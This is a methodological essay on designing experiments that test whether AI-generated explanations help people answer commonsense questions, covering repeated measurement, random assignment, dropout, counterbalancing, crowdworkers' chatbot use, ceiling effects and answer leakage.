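estimated benefit = τ + (c₀ − c₁)/2

The true average benefit of the explanation is τ. The average carry-over from the first answer to the second is c₀ for people who first answered without the explanation and c₁ for people who first answered with it. The estimate of τ is correct if c₀ and c₁ are equal, even if they aren't zero.

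When a question is repeated, c₀ and c₁ are unlikely to be equal. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by ten points and people who have read it remember it perfectly, so c₁ is also ten points. People who start without it gain two points from having thought about the question before, so c₀ is two. The estimated benefit is then 10 + (2 − 10)/2, or six points, which is four points below the real benefit.

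Researchers often use a statistical test to look for carry-over and average the results from the two orders if they find none. Liu and Zhang show that this is unreliable. They took real survey data on a three-point scale and lowered the second answers by 0.20 points in one of the two orders, and the test still did not detect a difference. They advise researchers to argue from the subject matter that carry-over should be about the same in both orders, and to report how large a difference in carry-over would overturn their conclusion.

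### When asking twice is worth the trouble

Liu and Zhang, like many others, nevertheless recommend repeated measurement. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared it with the usual single measurement in six survey experiments and found no significant difference in the measured effects. Jordan and colleagues found that repetition makes effects look somewhat smaller, but they still prefer it for most surveys because the results are much more precise.

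*The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025) illustrates the main advantages with an earlier experiment by List, in which men and women asked sports card dealers for a price. For six of the dealers, List compares the price each quoted to the first customer with the prices each quoted to both a man and a woman. The first customers' prices alone suggest that women paid $1.67 more on average. The full data give a difference of $10 and also show that three dealers charged the woman more, two charged both the same and one charged the man more.

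The first figure is so low partly because the men happened to approach some of the more expensive dealers. Comparing each dealer with himself removes that element of chance. Similarly, a before-and-after design prevents a difference in ability between two groups of annotators from being mistaken for an effect of the explanation. It also shows whom an explanation helped and whom it misled, while separate groups show only the difference between the averages. It needs fewer people too, and List mentions cases in which separate groups would have to be four to eight times as large.

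But the dealers did not know they were in an experiment. They bargained with customers all day, so one more was not unusual. List strongly recommends giving the same people both conditions in such cases, and urges much more caution when people know they are getting both. He cites an experiment by the economist Uri Gneezy in which people judged a car salesman's lie about the condition of a car. When the lie cost the buyer $250, 36% of the people who saw only that case called it very unfair. Among people who also saw a case in which the lie cost $1,000, only 18% called the $250 lie very unfair.

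An annotator who sees the same question twice, with a text in between, certainly notices the repetition. List's formal conditions are also hard to meet here. People must stay until the end, which is easy when the whole task takes a minute. But their answers must not change merely because time has passed, and extra thinking can change them. The earlier experimental condition must also have no effect on the later answer, yet a good explanation is supposed to teach the reader something. A long break might help people forget the question, but some would drop out or look up the answer in the meantime.

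Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn (2012), in *Experimental methods*, conclude that both kinds of design have merits and that the choice should depend on the research question. Asking twice can show who changes their mind after seeing an explanation, and in which direction, if the researcher reports all four combinations of first and second answers. But it is a poor way to measure how much an explanation would help someone who sees it with the question from the start, as most readers would.

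If researchers randomly choose whether each person first sees a question with or without its explanation, they can compare the first answers as they would in any study of separate groups. Nothing that happens later can affect those answers. Researchers can also show each person explanations for some questions and not for others, which keeps much of the advantage of comparing people with themselves without asking anyone the same question twice.

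## Using separate groups of people, and making them comparable

Researchers who use separate groups want to know how much more accurate annotators would be if all of them had the explanation than if none of them had it. As a formula,

τ = A₁ − A₀

Here A₁ is the average accuracy if everyone had the explanation, and A₀ is the average accuracy if nobody had it. Both averages cover the same people and the same questions.

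No one can observe both averages, so the explanation group's accuracy serves as an estimate of A₁ and the question-only group's as an estimate of A₀. Each person answers in only one condition, so an explanation can't influence anyone's unaided answers. Within the explanation group, one explanation may still help or confuse a reader on the next question.

This works only if the groups are alike apart from the explanation. If they aren't, then on average

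observed difference = effect of the explanation + difference the groups would have shown anyway

In the ELABOR experiment, the observed difference was three questions in a hundred. The workers who saw the elaborations answered 81 in a hundred correctly. If they would have answered 80 correctly without the elaborations, the elaborations added one correct answer. If they would have answered 75, the elaborations added six, and if they would have answered 83, the elaborations lowered their score by two.

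Separate groups work better for counting correct answers than for collecting ratings. The textbook chapter *Experimental Design* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked one group to rate how large the number 9 is, on a scale from 1 to 10, and another group to rate 221. The average rating was 5.13 for 9 and 3.10 for 221, presumably because people compared 9 with other one-digit numbers and 221 with other three-digit numbers. Likewise, two groups rating explanations could apply different standards. Counting correct answers avoids this problem because both groups' answers are checked against the same gold answers.

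### Separate groups are not necessarily random groups

If Wang and colleagues posted their two rounds as separate tasks without assigning workers at random, the two groups could have differed in several ways.

The time of day when a study opens can change who takes part. In July 2026, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues opened a survey to workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada on Prolific, a marketplace for research participants (*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 2026). Prolific had about 102,000 active workers in the United States and 53,500 in the United Kingdom, yet 71% of the 2,500 people who took the survey lived in the United Kingdom, partly because it opened during the British morning. Wang and colleagues accepted workers from English-speaking countries in general, so a morning round and an evening round could have drawn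 people with quite different schooling.

The groups can also differ in experience. Workers with fewer than 100 approved tasks were underrepresented in the same survey, which suggests that experienced workers take new tasks sooner. If they fill the first of two rounds, a rule against taking part twice, meant to prevent carry-over, keeps them out of the second and can make the groups less alike. Pay and screening may also change between rounds, for example if a researcher pays more for the longer task or tightens the entry requirements after some careless answers. A comparison group reused from an earlier study has the same weaknesses, and they are usually worse.

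Random assignment removes these systematic differences. In the strict form described in *Experimental Design*, each person has the same chance of entering each condition, and one person's assignment does not affect another's. Random assignment is different from random sampling, so drawing the ELABOR questions at random did not make the two groups of workers alike.

Random assignment can still put more able people in one group, especially when the groups are small. But it doesn't systematically favour either group, and the imbalance tends to shrink as the groups grow. Statistical tests allow for this chance imbalance, but they can't allow for an unknown difference between a morning group and an evening group.

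### A sound procedure

A researcher who wants to repeat the ELABOR experiment with comparable groups could proceed as follows.

1. Recruit everyone through one advertisement, with the same description and the same pay.
2. Screen people before assigning them, for example with a language check and a few practice questions. Whether someone passes then can't depend on the condition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also recommends recording people's relevant knowledge and experience with AI at this stage.
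3. Let a computer assign each person by chance. It can do this in blocks, so that two of every four people who arrive enter each group, in random order. This keeps the groups equal in size at every hour of the day.
4. Run both conditions at the same time, on pages that differ only in the explanation. List describes simultaneous assignment as part of the traditional approach in experimental economics.
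5. Block repeat entry, and check for people with several accounts.
6. Analyse everyone in the group to which chance assigned them, including people who ignored the explanation.

Account names alone may not be enough for the fifth step. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same survey on Mechanical Turk and Prolific. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Some workers may have been coordinating, or one person may have been using several accounts.

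Removing people who didn't read the explanation would probably make the groups less comparable. People who read it are probably more careful than those who don't, and the question-only group would still contain its careless members. Keeping everyone means the study measures the effect of showing an explanation, including to people who don't read it and so can't be helped by it.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, followed much of this procedure in Argentina. Their participants answered an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, and some could use an AI assistant. They first gave their consent and answered questions about themselves. The experimental website then randomly assigned the 1,795 who met the criteria. Sixteen per cent of the participants who had access to the assistant and finished the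 experiment never used it during the task, but the researchers kept them in the assistant group.

People can also behave differently because they know which group they are in. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that participants without AI may become discouraged when they learn that others have it, or may try harder to prove they can manage alone. Discouragement makes the help look more useful than it is, while extra effort makes it look less useful. A researcher can avoid both by not telling the question-only group about the explanations until the end. Cruces and colleagues let the people without the assistant try it afterwards, and 62% were interested. They also based bonuses on how people performed relative to others with the same access to AI and a similar education, so nobody competed for money against people with more help.

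### When people leave before the end

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but the researcher has answers only from those who stay. Suppose 200 annotators enter each group. Half of each group are careful people who get 90% of the questions right, and the other half are hurried people who get 66% right. The average is 78%. The explanations are long and completely useless, so the explanation group should also score 78%. But half of its hurried members see the amount of text and leave. The remaining 100 careful and 50 hurried people score

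(100 × 90% + 50 × 66%) / 150 = 82%

The useless explanations now appear to add four points, which is more than the gain in the ELABOR experiment. This is hard to correct afterwards because the score depends on how the missing answers are counted. The explanation group scores 61.5% if they all count as wrong and 86.5% if they all count as right. It is better to keep the task short and to tell everyone at the start how much reading it may involve, so that impatient people leave before they are assigned to a group.

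About a third of the people Cruces and colleagues assigned to the two groups did not finish. The completion rate was 64% with the assistant and 66% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups could still differ if, for example, one lost its hurried members and the other its least confident ones, so the researchers also compared the backgrounds of the people who finished. The two groups had similar backgrounds, but people can still differ in ways a questionnaire doesn't measure, such as patience.

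Excluding people after assignment can make groups less comparable, just as dropout can. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked people to check a language model's solutions to maths problems. One group saw ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and the other saw a more structured version that was about three times as long. Of 122 people recruited, 25 failed attention checks and 36 copied text at least twice, which might mean they were using outside tools. Some did both. Excluding all of them left 80 people, 37 who saw the structured version and 43 who saw the ordinary one. Schröppel doesn't report how many people were excluded from each group. Longer text could make people less attentive and more likely to paste it into a chatbot, so the exclusions may have removed different kinds of people from the two groups.

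*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports exclusions by condition for a writing experiment. In its second study, the researchers excluded 18 people who were writing without AI and 17 who were writing with it. Such similar numbers make a serious bias less likely but don't rule it out.

### Giving each person some questions with explanations

The main alternative to separate groups is counterbalancing. Each annotator answers one set of questions with explanations and another set without, and half of the annotators get the reverse assignment.

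Suppose a researcher splits 100 questions into two sets and randomly assigns annotators to group A or group B. By bad luck, the members of group A are four points better than average and those of group B four points worse. The first 50 questions are also five points easier than average, and the other 50 are five points harder. Average accuracy without help is 78%, and an explanation adds three points. The results would be:

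| | Questions 1–50 | Questions 51–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% (with explanations) | 77% (without) |
| Group B | 79% (without) | 72% (with explanations) |

The two results with explanations average 81%, and the two without average 78%, so the researcher finds the correct benefit of three points. Group A's greater ability raises one result with explanations and one without by the same amount, so it cancels out, as does the difference in difficulty. If group A had seen explanations for all 100 questions and group B for none, the scores would have been 85% and 74%, and the apparent benefit would have been 11 points.

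Counterbalancing makes it easier to detect a small benefit with a given number of people. It also works with more than two conditions. To compare no explanation, an elaboration and a rationale, for example, a researcher can rotate three sets of questions among three groups so that each set appears once in each condition.

If everyone started with the questions that have no explanations, the researcher could mistake the effects of practice or tiredness for an effect of the explanations. To avoid this, the researcher can have half of each group start with the questions that have explanations, or mix both kinds in random order for each person.

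Some spill-over remains whatever order is used, because an explanation for one question can affect the answer to another. For example, every QASC question combines two facts, and an annotator who notices that the explanations often link the two may start to look for such links on her own. Her unaided answers then improve, and the measured benefit shrinks. She may also put less effort into the unaided questions because they seem unfairly hard by comparison, which makes the benefit look larger.

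People can also come to trust or distrust the explanations. Someone who has read ELABOR's claim that fluoride stops water from decaying may ignore the next explanation, even if it is good. After several accurate explanations, the same person might accept a false one without thinking. This also happens with separate groups if each person reads many explanations, and something similar would presumably happen to regular users of such a system. A researcher who wants to know how people respond to their first explanation can compare only each person's first answer, but would need many more people.

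*Experimental Design* recommends testing the same people in all conditions if there is enough time and carry-over is not a serious concern. Commonsense questions are short and cover unrelated topics, so an explanation of polar bears' fur is unlikely to help much with a question about earthquakes. Counterbalancing is therefore probably the better use of a limited budget. Separate groups are safer when the explanations teach a general method that people could apply to every later question.

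### When annotators ask an AI

In all these designs, the people who are shown no explanation must answer without help. An annotator working at home can paste a question into a chatbot, which may give both an answer and an explanation.

Suppose the true accuracies are 78% without the explanation and 81% with it, and an AI gets 98% of the questions right. If a share *u* of a group copies the AI's answers, and these people are otherwise typical, the group's accuracy is

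(1 − u) × own accuracy + u × 98%

If 30% of the question-only group consult the AI and nobody in the explanation group does, the question-only group scores 0.7 × 78% + 0.3 × 98%, or 84%. The explanation then seems to reduce accuracy by three points, although it actually adds three. If 30% of both groups consult the AI, the difference has the right sign but is too small.

| Question-only group using AI | Explanation group using AI | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Apparent benefit |
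|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 78.0% | 81.0% | +3.0 points |
| 13% | 0% | 80.6% | 81.0% | +0.4 points |
| 30% | 0% | 84.0% | 81.0% | −3.0 points |
| 30% | 30% | 84.0% | 86.1% | +2.1 points |

Unequal use is plausible, since people with an explanation have less need for other help. In the experiment by Cruces and colleagues, 31% of the participants without the AI assistant left the page during the task, against 19% of those with it, although the instructions forbade this. The researchers suspected 13% of the people without the assistant of using an AI elsewhere. An explanation is a weaker substitute for a chatbot than a built-in assistant is, so it may reduce cheating less. But according to the table, cheating by 13% of one group would hide most of a three-point benefit. Counterbalancing doesn't solve this, because the same person may consult an AI only for the questions that come without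 an explanation.

Measurements of how often online workers use AI vary widely. Sehgal and colleagues measured this most directly, by comparing the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with the times when they worked on studies. All of the workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. They used it for help in only 1% of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, although 68% of the workers did so at least once. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher, because most of the workers also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't check.

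Other studies found more AI use. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* examined the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants from 2025 and found that about 9% had submitted text they probably hadn't written themselves. In Xu and Malkin's survey from the same summer, 8% of Prolific participants seemed to have used AI, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, though both groups had approval rates above 98%. The ELABOR workers had passed a similar filter, but a researcher repeating that experiment on Mechanical Turk today could not rely on it to screen out AI use.

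The higher Prolific figures come from studies in which people had to write answers, where a chatbot saves more effort than it does on a multiple-choice question. Multiple-choice studies are also at risk, since about half of the assisted submissions Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Assistance was also more common in longer and better-paid tasks, so a bonus for correct answers might encourage it.

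AI use doesn't always raise scores. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research*, suspected AI users did much better than others on some measures. But Xu and Malkin found that only 67.4% of suspected users passed a multiple-choice reading check, against 90.9% of other participants. All the chatbots the researchers tried passed it. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. In a QASC experiment, such people would pull a group's accuracy down towards the 12.5% expected from guessing.

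Programs that complete whole studies by themselves seem to be less common so far. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes an analysis in which chatbots appeared to have completed 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk, but Sehgal and colleagues put the share at no more than 1% on most platforms.

### Reducing outside help

The simplest countermeasure is to ask people not to use AI and tell them why. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI generated responses in my study?* cites research in which this lowered use from 10.9% to 7.1%. It also suggests blocking copying and pasting, or showing the text as an image. Workers can get around both by sending a screenshot to a chatbot.

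Trying to block AI use can also backfire. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to have used AI, and 29.4% gave very poor answers, such as "yes" to a question that required an explanation. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create* had people work in full-screen mode and ended a session after six warnings, but acknowledges that this can't stop someone from using a second device.

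Detecting AI use afterwards is harder with multiple-choice questions than with written answers. Keystroke records are little help when a person only clicks on an option, and Prolific's detector of AI answers covers only open-ended questions. A researcher can record how often people leave the page, but Xu and Malkin found that this missed many suspected AI users and flagged many other people. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) adds that automatically excluding people for unusual behaviour may be unfair to those who use assistive technology.

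Because a few workers account for most of the AI use, it makes sense to look for them before assignment. Without the top 5% of users, the rate of AI use that Sehgal and colleagues measured would have fallen from 1% to 0.4%. They recommend that platforms combine warning signs from many studies, since a single researcher sees too little of each worker. The risk of losing payment is not much of a deterrent at present, since workers were paid for all 60 of the assisted submissions that came from studies that clearly prohibited AI and had a recorded payment decision.

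The researcher should apply the same measures to both groups and report the number of suspected users in each. The main analysis can include everyone, and a second can exclude suspected users. If the results differ, the researcher could repeat the experiment in a supervised room where people can't use their phones.

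## Choosing the questions and what each group is shown

Even well-matched groups will hardly differ if the questions are too easy. In the ELABOR experiment, workers answered 78 of 100 questions correctly without help, so the elaborations could add at most 22 correct answers. They could also reduce the count, because a text can lead people away from a right answer. Let A₀ be the accuracy without an explanation, *h* the share of wrong answers that the explanation corrects, and *d* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

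benefit = h × (1 − A₀) − d × A₀

Suppose an explanation corrects a quarter of the wrong answers and spoils 3% of the right ones. Its benefit depends heavily on the questions:

| Accuracy without the explanation | Points gained | Points lost | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 | 1.5 | +11.0 |
| 78% | 5.5 | 2.3 | +3.2 |
| 93% | 1.8 | 2.8 | −1.0 |

The middle row happens to be close to ELABOR's result, but nobody knows how many answers the elaborations corrected or made wrong. The bottom row shows a ceiling effect, in which accuracy without help is so high that help can't raise it much. Some people could plausibly switch to a wrong answer even when the text supports the right one. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, found that people rated the gold answers to commonsense questions slightly less plausible, on average, after reading a language model's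 arguments for them.

The number of options also affects how much an explanation can raise accuracy. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a yes/no question will guess right half the time, so teaching her the answer raises her expected accuracy by only 50 percentage points. With QASC's eight options, the gain is 87.5 points.

### Why published accuracies are a poor guide

A dataset's published human accuracy can be much higher than the accuracy of the people in a new study, so it can understate how much room explanations have to improve their answers. The ELABOR workers' 78% was 15 points below the published figure for QASC. In *From Data to Commonsense Reasoning* (Krause and Stolzenburg, 2024), 81 people averaged 69% on an online questionnaire with 20 questions, two from each of ten commonsense datasets. They did worst on CommonsenseQA, where the published accuracy is 88.9%. On Social IQA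 they got 55%, compared with a published figure of at least 84%.

With only two questions per dataset, one confusing question can ruin a dataset's score, so the individual scores mean little. Published accuracies also tend to be higher for more general reasons.

One is the majority vote. Talmor and colleagues got the 88.9% by having five workers answer each of 100 random questions and scoring the majority answer, while Krause and Stolzenburg averaged individual scores. If five people each independently have a 75% chance of getting a question right, at least three of them will be right about 90% of the time. The vote helps less in practice, because some questions mislead most people, but it could still account for much of the gap.

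Dataset creators also remove questions that people disagree about. Khot and colleagues had five workers answer each draft question for QASC and dropped it if at least two got it wrong or considered it unanswerable. They later restored many of these questions with new wrong options. For the development and test questions, three more workers marked every option that could be a valid answer. The team then removed any wrong option that at least one of these workers had marked, and dropped a fifth of the questions. The ELABOR workers answered questions that had passed these checks, which makes their 78% more surprising.

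The participants also differ. Most of Krause and Stolzenburg's came from India or Germany. Their English was mostly advanced or excellent, but common sense varies between cultures. The questionnaire took about 25 minutes, and a volunteer on the twentieth question may be less patient than a paid worker on the first.

It is therefore better to run a small pilot study with the same kind of people, pay, instructions and scoring as the main study.

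### Finding questions that leave room

Joshi and colleagues avoided CommonsenseQA, where people outperformed the models of the time. They argue that on such a task, a model's rationale can only build trust or show how the model reached its answer. They also wanted questions whose answers were not too subjective.

Krause and Stolzenburg's comparison with models is out of date, because Llama 3, a model from 2024, outscored their participants on all ten datasets. But a better model doesn't by itself mean that explanations can help people more. If nearly everyone already knows where to stand to see a waterfall without getting wet, even a perfect explanation can improve accuracy very little. Talmor and colleagues deliberately collected questions that people could answer easily.

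A programming study shows how the type of question can matter. Bernstein, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming*, gave 971 first-year students short programs with explanations by GPT-4o. Some students saw three general explanations of the same program, while others saw one explanation of what the code does, one of the concept behind it and one of its goal. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was above 87% in every condition, with no significant differences.

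The students also answered questions in their own words, where scores had much more room to improve. For one program, 47.9% of the answers were correct with the varied explanations and 40.2% with the general ones. For the other two programs, the gap was again about eight points. The difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, so the varied explanations may not be better. Still, the multiple-choice questions could hardly have revealed an eight-point benefit when almost nine in ten students were already right. Every student had some explanation, so the study couldn't measure how much the explanations helped compared with none.

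Researchers can also keep multiple-choice questions and use only the hard ones. This makes a benefit easier to detect, but it changes what they can claim. Suppose an explanation adds 12 points on the hardest fifth of the questions and costs one point on the rest. Over the whole dataset, the benefit is

0.2 × 12 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 points

A study of only the hard questions would find a 12-point effect. That figure is right for people who ask for help only when they are stuck, but not for people who see an explanation with every question. A researcher interested in both groups can include a random sample of the easier questions and report the results for hard and easy questions separately.

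The researcher must choose the hard questions using answers that don't count in the final comparison. Suppose 100 questions are equally hard, and any person has a 78% chance of getting each one right. One person answers each question, and 22 answers are wrong. The researcher picks those 22 questions as the hard ones and gives them to new people with a useless explanation. The new people still have a 78% chance on each question, so they get about 17 right. Because the first answers to these questions were all wrong, the useless explanation appears to have raised the score from 0 to 17.

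This happens because some of the 22 wrong answers were bad luck, and people usually won't be unlucky on the same questions again. The effect is smaller if several people answer each question in the pilot, but it doesn't disappear. The remedy is to use the pilot answers only to choose questions, then give those questions to a new question-only group and a new explanation group. In this example, both groups would get about 17 right, and the researcher would correctly find no benefit.

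### When the gold answer is in doubt

Some questions seem hard only because the gold answer is doubtful. One Social IQA question describes Ash, who "redeemed themselves after retaking the test they failed", and asks whether Ash will feel relieved, accomplished or proud. Five people rated how plausible each answer was, and "proud" had the highest average, but it isn't the gold answer.

*Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* reports that in both Social IQA and CommonsenseQA, the option people rated most plausible differed from the gold answer in 22.4% of sampled questions. The researchers inspected these questions and found that many were ambiguous or had options that didn't fit the wording. A few had no obvious fault, so some mismatches were probably noise in the ratings.

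Other annotators saw the whole question with all its options and picked the best one. The researchers compared their choices with the gold answers:

| Questions | Social IQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated option differs from the gold answer | 71.2% | 70.4% |
| Highest-rated option is the gold answer | 94.4% | 92.6% |
| All | 89.1% | 87.4% |

More than half of the disagreements with the gold answers came from less than a quarter of the questions. A researcher who selects questions that people get wrong will collect many doubtful ones.

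On a doubtful question, a careful and accurate explanation may lead people away from the gold answer, which counts against the explanation. A text that merely pushes people towards the gold answer, as ELABOR's text about fluoride might, gets credit even though it leaves them no better informed.

Removing the doubtful questions brings back the ceiling effect, because people already agree with the gold answer on more than 92% of the rest. The most useful questions are hard because people lack a fact, but have an answer that nearly everyone accepts once they know that fact. Researchers could look for such questions in QASC, where each question comes with the two facts that its writer combined. They could give a question to one pilot group without the facts and to another with them. If most people miss the gold answer without the facts and choose it with them, the question is suitable.

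The researcher should finalize the list of questions before the main study begins. If someone notices a doubtful gold answer afterwards, it is safest to report the results both with and without that question. Otherwise, the researcher will be too tempted to discard mainly the questions on which the explanation did badly.

### What the comparison group sees

The question-only group is the most common comparison, but a difference from that group can have several causes. The explanation may have supplied useful knowledge, or it may simply have stated the answer. Having a text to read may also have made people slow down and think. Other comparison groups can help to separate these effects. For the question about how polar bears survive, they might see the following:

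| Shown with the question | Example | What a difference from the explanation group measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | All effects of the explanation together |
| The model's answer | "Suggested answer: grows fur" | What the explanation adds to the bare answer |
| An irrelevant text of equal length | Three sentences about building bridges | The effect of what the explanation contains, apart from the effect of having a text to read |
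| A restatement of the answer | "A polar bear grows fur to survive in its environment." | The effect of the reasons and background knowledge, apart from the effect of stating the answer in a sentence |

The suggested answer must be the one the explanation supports, even when that answer is wrong. Otherwise the two groups receive different advice, and the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the reasons. The irrelevant text might annoy or distract people and lower their accuracy, which would make the explanation look better than it is. A question-only group is worth keeping because it can reveal such a drop.

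Suppose a study finds these accuracies:

- question only: 78%
- irrelevant text: 77%
- model's answer: 86%
- restatement: 87%
- explanation: 88%

People shown the explanation score ten points higher than people shown only the question, but only two points higher than those shown the model's answer and one point higher than those shown the restatement. Since seeing the answer alone raises scores by eight points, a researcher whose only comparison was the question-only group might mistakenly credit the ten points to background knowledge.

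The background knowledge may still be useful, because some people might have worked out the answer from it if they hadn't been told. To test this, the researcher needs another group that reads the explanation with the answer removed, as the participants in *LLM4Trust* did.

Wang and colleagues tested ELABOR with the question-only group as the sole comparison. Even if the elaborations produced the three extra correct answers, the experiment can't show whether people learned something, found the answer in the text or just read the question more carefully.

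Wang and colleagues compared helpful elaborations with randomly chosen ones, but only on their model. The random text was still an elaboration of the same question, so the comparison tested the choice of text rather than the effect of having any text. Running the same comparison with people would have been informative.

### When the text gives the answer away

An elaboration can contain an answer even though it isn't supposed to defend one. Wang and colleagues print nine of ELABOR's elaborations from their human evaluations, and four include the gold answer word for word. For example, the one about how to find out what something weighs begins "Weighing is done by using a scale", and the gold answer is "using a scale". The nine are selected examples, so the proportion among all 100 could be quite different.

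In that example, the knowledge is the answer, so a reader who didn't know how to weigh something has learned how. The text for another question, which asks what the extinct pelycosaurs gave rise to, is less informative. The gold answer is "mammals", and the elaboration mentions "amphibians and mammals" as animals with reptilian characteristics. A reader could pick "mammals" because the word appears in the text, without learning anything about pelycosaurs. This is answer leakage, where an explanation gives away the gold answer without supplying knowledge that supports it.

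In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) studied the problem in two collections of crowdsourced rationales for CommonsenseQA, CoS-E and ECQA. CoS-E rationales are mostly short, while ECQA rationales are longer and also give reasons against the wrong options. Sun and colleagues call it a leak whenever a rationale gives away the answer, even if it also contains useful knowledge.

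In one test, people saw the rationale and the options for 100 questions, but not the questions themselves. Three people judged each case and could reply that they couldn't tell. The majority picked the gold answer in 43% of cases with the CoS-E rationales and 78% with those from ECQA. People can therefore use a rationale to pick the gold answer without understanding how it answers the question.

One question in the study asks in which Spanish-speaking North American country you can get a great cup of coffee. The options are Mildred's coffee shop, Mexico, a diner, a kitchen and a canteen, and the CoS-E rationale is "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country." Anyone who sees only the options and the rationale will guess Mexico. The rationale adds a fact about coffee but leaves out that Mexico is a Spanish-speaking country in North America, which is what the question asks about.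 The rationale would probably make no difference in an accuracy test, because Mexico is the only country among the options.

To find out whether the rationales contained more than the answer, Sun and colleagues wrote restatements that turned each question into a statement containing the answer, such as "Adults use glue sticks in their offices." For ECQA, they added a sentence that ruled out the other options without giving a reason. Workers saw the question, the correct answer, the rationale and the restatement, and chose which of the two texts they would use to explain the answer to someone without the necessary background knowledge.

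| Preferred text | CoS-E | ECQA |
|---|---|---|
| The original rationale | 3% | 73% |
| The restatement | 5% | 9% |
| Neither | 92% | 14% |
| Either | 0% | 4% |

Workers found the CoS-E rationales no better than restatements. Most ECQA rationales seemed to offer more than that, although they revealed the answer more often. These are preferences, which can be a poor guide to what helps people, but the same restatements could be used in an experiment that counts correct answers.

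One of the researchers also sorted all 1,221 rationales in CoS-E's development set by hand:

| | Gives away the answer | Doesn't give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background knowledge | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| Adds no background knowledge | 44.8% | 43.7% |

The bottom left cell is answer leakage, as defined above. For a question about where to find a cheap book, one rationale in this cell is "discount shop retail shop". The rarest kind of rationale adds knowledge without giving away the answer. One question asks what would not be true of a basketball that had a hole in it but kept its general shape. The rationale is "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it", and the reader still has to conclude that the ball would not be full of air.

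Explanations that give away the answer can greatly raise a model's score. Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, trained a small language model on CommonsenseQA questions with and without the ECQA rationales. Its accuracy was 57.2% without them and 98.9% when they were included in both training and testing. Sun and colleagues point out that ECQA rationales always begin with the correct option, so a model can learn to look there. They suggest shuffling the sentences. A person who reads many explanations in the same format could also learn where to find the answer.

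### When giving away the answer is a flaw

If the aim is for people to end up with the right answer, the explanation can state it. Someone who asks a chatbot what to use for weighing flour probably wants to hear "a scale". Sun and colleagues also note that leaking the answer doesn't make a rationale less useful for understanding it. The main concern in such a study is how often the explanation gives away a wrong answer.

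An explanation that gives away the answer lets people score well by copying, which is a serious flaw if the aim is to test whether the explanation conveys knowledge. A good check is to add related questions with the opposite answer, as Joshi and colleagues did.

Joshi and colleagues also asked workers to judge whether rationales for StrategyQA questions directly gave away the model's answer. In their statistical analysis, this made almost no difference to how likely a rationale was to be useful. The models were often wrong, which is probably why a clearly stated answer misled some people and helped others. If a model is nearly always right, rationales that state its answer should help people answer correctly much more often, even if people learn nothing else from them.

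A researcher can measure how often explanations give away the answer by repeating Sun and colleagues' test on the explanations in the study. People who aren't in the main experiment try to pick the answer from the options and the explanation, without seeing the question, and can say they can't tell. The researcher can report the benefit separately for explanations that give away the answer and those that don't. For each set, the researcher needs to compare aided and unaided answers to the same questions, since one set may contain easier questions.

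### Which explanations enter the study

Using every explanation the system produces, including those behind wrong answers, is the best way to estimate how much the system would help its users. Joshi and colleagues did this, and Wang and colleagues apparently did too. They drew the 100 questions at random and mention no exclusions. ELABOR got between 23% and 46% of QASC's development questions wrong, depending on the answer predictor, so the workers probably read quite a few elaborations that had led the system to a wrong answer.

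Other researchers keep only the explanations for correct answers. In *Characterizing Large Language Models as Rationalizers of Knowledge-intensive Tasks*, Mishra, Rahman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 explain another model's answers to questions from CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. In two of their studies, crowd workers rated only explanations for correct answers, so that wrong answers wouldn't affect their judgement of the writing. A third study, with staff at an industrial research laboratory, also included explanations for wrong answers, and people's trust in the explanations fell.

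The selection makes sense for judging the writing, but it can greatly exaggerate how much a system helps people answer questions. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. Its explanations add eight points when it is right and cost 15 points when it is wrong. The overall benefit is

0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 15 = 3.4 points

A study that showed people only the explanations for the model's correct answers would find an eight-point difference. But the researcher has to look up the gold answers to select those explanations, and a person using the system can't do that.

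The selected questions are also likely to be easier for people, which leaves less room for explanations to help. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions*, the language models on average agreed with the gold answer on 53.8% of the doubtful Social IQA questions and 84.1% of the others, and people also agreed with it more often on the others. If the researcher compares the explanation group's score on the selected questions with the question-only group's score on the full set, even useless explanations will seem to help.

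It is fairer to filter out bad explanations with a check that doesn't use the gold answers. Mishra and colleagues had the system review an answer before explaining it, and found that simple checks could catch up to 71% of the wrong answers. A study of such a system should include every explanation that passes the check, right or wrong. It should also include the questions whose explanations the check withheld, since users would have to answer those without help.

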